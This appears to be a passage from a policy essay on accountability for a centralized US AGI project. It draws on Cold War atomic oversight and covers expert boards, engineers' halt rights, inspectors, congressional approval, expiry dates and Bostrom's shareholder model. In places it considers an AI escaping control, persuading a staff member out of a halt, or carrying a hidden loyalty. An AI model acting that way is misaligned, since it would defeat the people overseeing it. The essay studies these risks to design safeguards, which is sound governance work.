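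Good design could restore some of the checks that the merger removed. Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting the project to training and safety testing, and making it share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar's main objection is that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". OpenAI sells its models without being ordered to, because it would lose money if it didn't. A monopoly would share its models only as long as someone in authority required it to, and that person could change their mind. Davidson and Hadshar say they have seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring its checks.

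Davidson and Hadshar think a single project would probably do more harm than good, but they are more confident that nobody should be sure either way. Pooling American chips might give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to work on safety. It might also lead China to merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause development. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for more caution.

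The best case for a single project appears in a comment under their post. The commenter compares building advanced AI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each project has a 5% chance of producing an AI that nobody can control, five projects have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. That calculation assumes the risks are independent. Companies that use similar methods would probably make similar mistakes, which would lower the 23% figure. But if one disaster is enough to ruin everything, having fewer projects is still better.

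Davidson replied that one careful company could also save the rest, for example by finding a way to make AI safe or by proving that the usual methods are dangerous. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets with their competitors. Davidson accepted that a single project could easily become the better option once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

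With several projects, theft raises a similar problem, because a spy needs to break into only one. In the commenter's hypothetical example, a spy has a 50% chance of robbing a single project. If he has to divide his efforts among three, his chance against each falls to 33%, but his chance of robbing at least one rises to 70%. One author answered that the government could probably protect between two and five projects well. A merged project might also be easier to infiltrate if it replaced three laboratories of 100 people each with a staff of 1,000. In a later reply, one author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

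### What Congress did with the atom

The United States has already tried to build an accountable monopoly on a decisive technology. In October 1945 the Truman administration backed a bill, drafted by the War Department, that would have kept the armed forces closely involved in atomic energy. Some senators feared the bill would suggest that atomic energy was only useful for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 instead created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members needed Senate approval. On 1 January 1947 the Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories and staff.

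Congress also set up an unusually strong overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Nearly every member of Congress had voted for the bomb during the war without knowing it, but the committee's 18 members had access to the secrets, a specialist staff and the power to say no. The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and all atomic legislation went through the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 report for Congress. The committee could also intervene in some executive decisions before they were final. In 1951 the Senate gave three of the committee's members seats on its appropriations committee for atomic matters, which Power Magazine describes as essentially ceding the power of the purse.

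The Joint Committee used that power mostly to push for more nuclear development. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, urged Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. A 1962 study quoted by the Congressional Research Service credits the committee with that decision, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with almost every development in civilian nuclear power. The committee kept pressing for more bomb material whichever party controlled it. Its former staff director, William Borden, wrote the letter that led the Commission to revoke the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired the scientific advisers.

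Many voters wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, so the committee may have represented them quite well. But hardly anyone else in Congress could make the opposite case. Other committees could not see the restricted data, and even in 1974 many legislators felt badly informed about nuclear matters. That year Senator Stuart Symington, who sat on the Joint Committee, introduced a bill to get the Senate more information. The Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In the 1960s a growing number of critics thought its radiation rules were too lax. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation in 1975, and Congress abolished the Joint Committee two years later.

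A joint committee on AI, like the one Deeks proposes, could develop the same enthusiasm, especially if its members came from states with large data centres. Two committees with equal access to the project would work more slowly and might leak more, but one could have a reason to contradict the other. Copying the old committee's rules might also not recreate its strength, because the Congressional Research Service attributes much of that strength to personalities and circumstances.

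### Boards, pauses and inspectors

A president and a few advisers would probably decide whether to have a single project, while lower-level officials worked out the details. Another commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post therefore thinks outsiders can do more good by preparing a sound design than by arguing over the number of projects. The table lists some of the main options, the accountability conditions each would help meet, and who could undo it.

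| Design | Conditions it helps to meet | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert board with binding votes | Judgement, sanction | The president, by dismissing members; Congress, by a new law |
| Right of any engineer to halt training | Information, timing | The project's managers, unless a law protects it |
| Inspector general or outside auditor | Information | The president, by dismissing the inspector or withdrawing the auditor's security clearance |
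| Approval of sensitive uses by Congress | Judgement, sanction | Congress, by a new law; prosecutors, by not enforcing it |
| Expiry date for the project's powers | Sanction, timing | Congress, by renewing them without a serious review |
| Copies of the models for Congress and the courts | Information, judgement, timing | The project, by holding back its newest version |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a civilian board of technical experts. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before starting a large training run, before staff used the new model in their own research, and before giving the model access to more systems or data. Each time, the engineers would have to show that it was safe to continue, just as the designers of a nuclear reactor must show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in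 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, so this rule would probably force the project to pause.

Her plan also lets people act quickly. Any engineer who saw an extreme danger could halt a training run at once, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and he would have no contact with the model, so that it could not talk him out of the halt. Senior staff would have to approve a longer halt, and the board would decide when training could resume. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send emergency intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even in a fast takeoff, a project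 with these rules could react within a day, before Congress could hold a hearing.

The plan mainly addresses accidents, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the risks of concentrated power to others. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and, as far as possible, stay out of decisions about its use. A model that reliably obeyed every order from the president, including illegal ones, could therefore pass all the board's tests, unless the law also required law-following AI.

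A president could also weaken the board without changing the law. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has five members confirmed by the Senate, no more than three from the same party. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one member, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. The Supreme Court had already let him remove members of other independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals in court. A president can also leave seats empty, but the law could discourage this by requiring a fixed number of votes for approval, however many seats are filled. If approval took four votes on a five-member board, two vacancies would block every approval and stall the president's own project.

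If several bodies chose the board, for example the president, the leaders of both parties in Congress, and the courts, that could prevent any one of them from filling it with allies, but under American constitutional law such a board probably couldn't order the project to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a commission partly chosen by congressional leaders could not enforce election law, and in 1986 that Congress could not give executive power to an official whom only Congress could remove. A board that Congress helped to choose could still investigate the project and publish its findings. A board with the power to stop the project would probably consist of people whom the president had nominated and might be able to dismiss.

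Auditors have the same problem in a milder form. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who monitored the rebuilding of Afghanistan but with AI expertise, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office would be a safer place for the audit, because its head serves a 15-year term and a president cannot dismiss him. A president could still withdraw the auditors' security clearances, which courts largely leave to the executive, but the auditors could then at least tell Congress that the president had shut them out.

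### Stopping unless Congress says yes

Congress has more freedom when it makes the decision itself. O'Keefe proposes requiring the president to get a new law for each sensitive use of AI, which would restore something like the Joint Committee's old power to intervene early. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot reserve a right to cancel executive decisions by votes that the president has no chance to veto. O'Keefe's proposal avoids this problem because each sensitive use would be banned until Congress authorized it, so Congress could block a system by not passing a law.

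O'Keefe thinks legislators would find it easier to judge a particular system than to write general rules for all of them. Senators regularly question nominees about their past behavior, even though no law can define good character, and they could examine an AI system's record similarly. An approval could limit which updates the agency may install and become void if the agency broke any condition. His proposed office of experts would have separate staff for the majority and minority parties, so each would have advisers it trusted. That might have helped the Joint Committee, where almost everyone with access to the secrets wanted to build more bombs.

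He would exempt testing and development, because Congress can't judge a system that nobody has built. But as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a model could escape human control before its training is complete, and a thief could steal a finished one while only the project's own staff were using it. The project would therefore need both something like her board to oversee the laboratory and his plan to cover what the government did with the results. The exemption also needs careful wording, or an agency could call the surveillance of a whole city a test. O'Keefe thinks legislators can word it to prevent that.

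Enforcement is a bigger worry. The ban's criminal penalties for officials would resemble those in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not approved. But the government has apparently never prosecuted anyone under that act. The Justice Department would decide whether to bring charges for breaking the ban, and the president could pardon the people involved. Suppliers' lawyers might take the threat of prosecution more seriously than officials who expected a pardon, but that safeguard would mostly be gone if the government had already absorbed the AI companies.

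An expiry date also lets Congress stop the project by doing nothing. The US constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, largely because its framers feared a permanent army under one person's control. Congress could likewise set the project's funding and its right to train new models to expire every two years, or much sooner during a fast takeoff. Several Patriot Act powers lapsed in March 2020 because the two chambers failed to agree on renewing them, but the FBI could keep using them in investigations that had already begun. An AI project would surely want a similar exception for models it had already trained, so the law would have to specify whether to delete those models, lock them away or keep them running.

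Expiry dates on the project's powers work best early on. After five years, the army, hospitals and tax office might all depend on the project's systems, and few legislators would vote to switch them off. Legislators might then renew the powers each time with little debate.

### Copies for Congress and the courts

Legislators and judges could also have their own copies of the project's models. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a leading company could be required to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. A similar rule could require the project to give weights to Congress and the courts. If Congress and the courts ran the copies on their own computers, a president couldn't switch them off. Congressional staff could use a copy to search the project's audit logs or to try out a system before a vote, and a judge could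 use one to check a technical claim that otherwise only the government's experts could assess.

The copies would age quickly, though. If AI were progressing at nine times its old pace, a six-month-old model would be as outdated as a four-and-a-half-year-old model was before. The law would have to require a fresh copy of each new model, and an independent party would have to check that it matched the one the project used. Even an exact copy could carry a hidden loyalty to the president. Each copy would also give thieves another target, which is a serious drawback if the models are dangerous. But older, weaker versions might still be good enough for much of this work.

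### Bostrom's alternative to a government project

None of these designs gives foreigners a say, which would require a wider arrangement such as a coalition of democracies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) instead proposes leaving AGI development to private companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The companies would follow ordinary law and any safety rules set by the host government. Bostrom thinks the present system is already fairly close to this, so his proposal is partly an argument against changing it.

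He points out that nationalizing AI in the United States would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership and control. He compares this with shareholding using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. An American government project would be slightly more unequal, at about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake.

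The comparison works better for profits than for power. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares. In his example, anyone may buy shares with one vote each, while founders and other key parties get shares with 1,000 votes each. If the second kind made up only 1% of all shares, their owners would have about 91% of the votes, so a few people could run a company owned by people all over the world. Americans would also lose their equal say, since each has one vote in an election but the richest 1% own more than half of the country's publicly traded shares. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

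His other reasons for private ownership are more persuasive. Property law is old and well tested, while an AI project set up by Congress would be new. Aschenbrenner also appealed to old institutions when he argued for government control, so this point doesn't clearly favour either side. But private ownership does divide control, since the company can refuse to build something and the government can forbid its release. Rich and powerful investors would also have a personal reason to defend the company's independence, and rival countries that owned shares might be less tempted to sabotage it.

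In return, the public would give up much of its control. The American government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. These promises would rule out Sanders's 50% tax. The government could still block a dangerous product, but it couldn't replace reckless managers or make the company work on something the public needed and investors didn't want. Bostrom would back the promises with physical obstacles, such as data centres abroad. He even suggests that data centres could run only while enough countries kept sending them coded permission. If an American president tried to seize the company, foreign governments could then shut the data centres down by withholding permission. But they could do the same if Congress, with the support of most voters, wanted to take over the company because it was dangerous.

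*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) summarises the main criticisms of Bostrom's model. Wei Dai objects that the model would reward executives and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that governments don't currently tax people for increasing such risks, and that moral criticism may be a better response than punishing them afterwards. He would accept higher taxes, but not rates close to 100%. Others doubt that the United States can credibly promise to respect investors' property. Bostrom answers that demand for US bonds is still high.

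His safeguards are a matter of policy too. One Congress cannot stop the next from changing an ordinary law, and the government can badly harm a company without seizing it, as Anthropic found in 2026. But shareholders could at least go to court to defend the arrangement, as Anthropic did.

A fast takeoff would make the governance model harder to sustain. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow, so he would bring the company and the government closer together through regular meetings between executives and senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or even a formal partnership. That would be hard to distinguish from soft nationalization. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there were only one, the government might block its competitors or help it buy them, and no outsider would have both the skill and the motive to expose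 what the company was doing.
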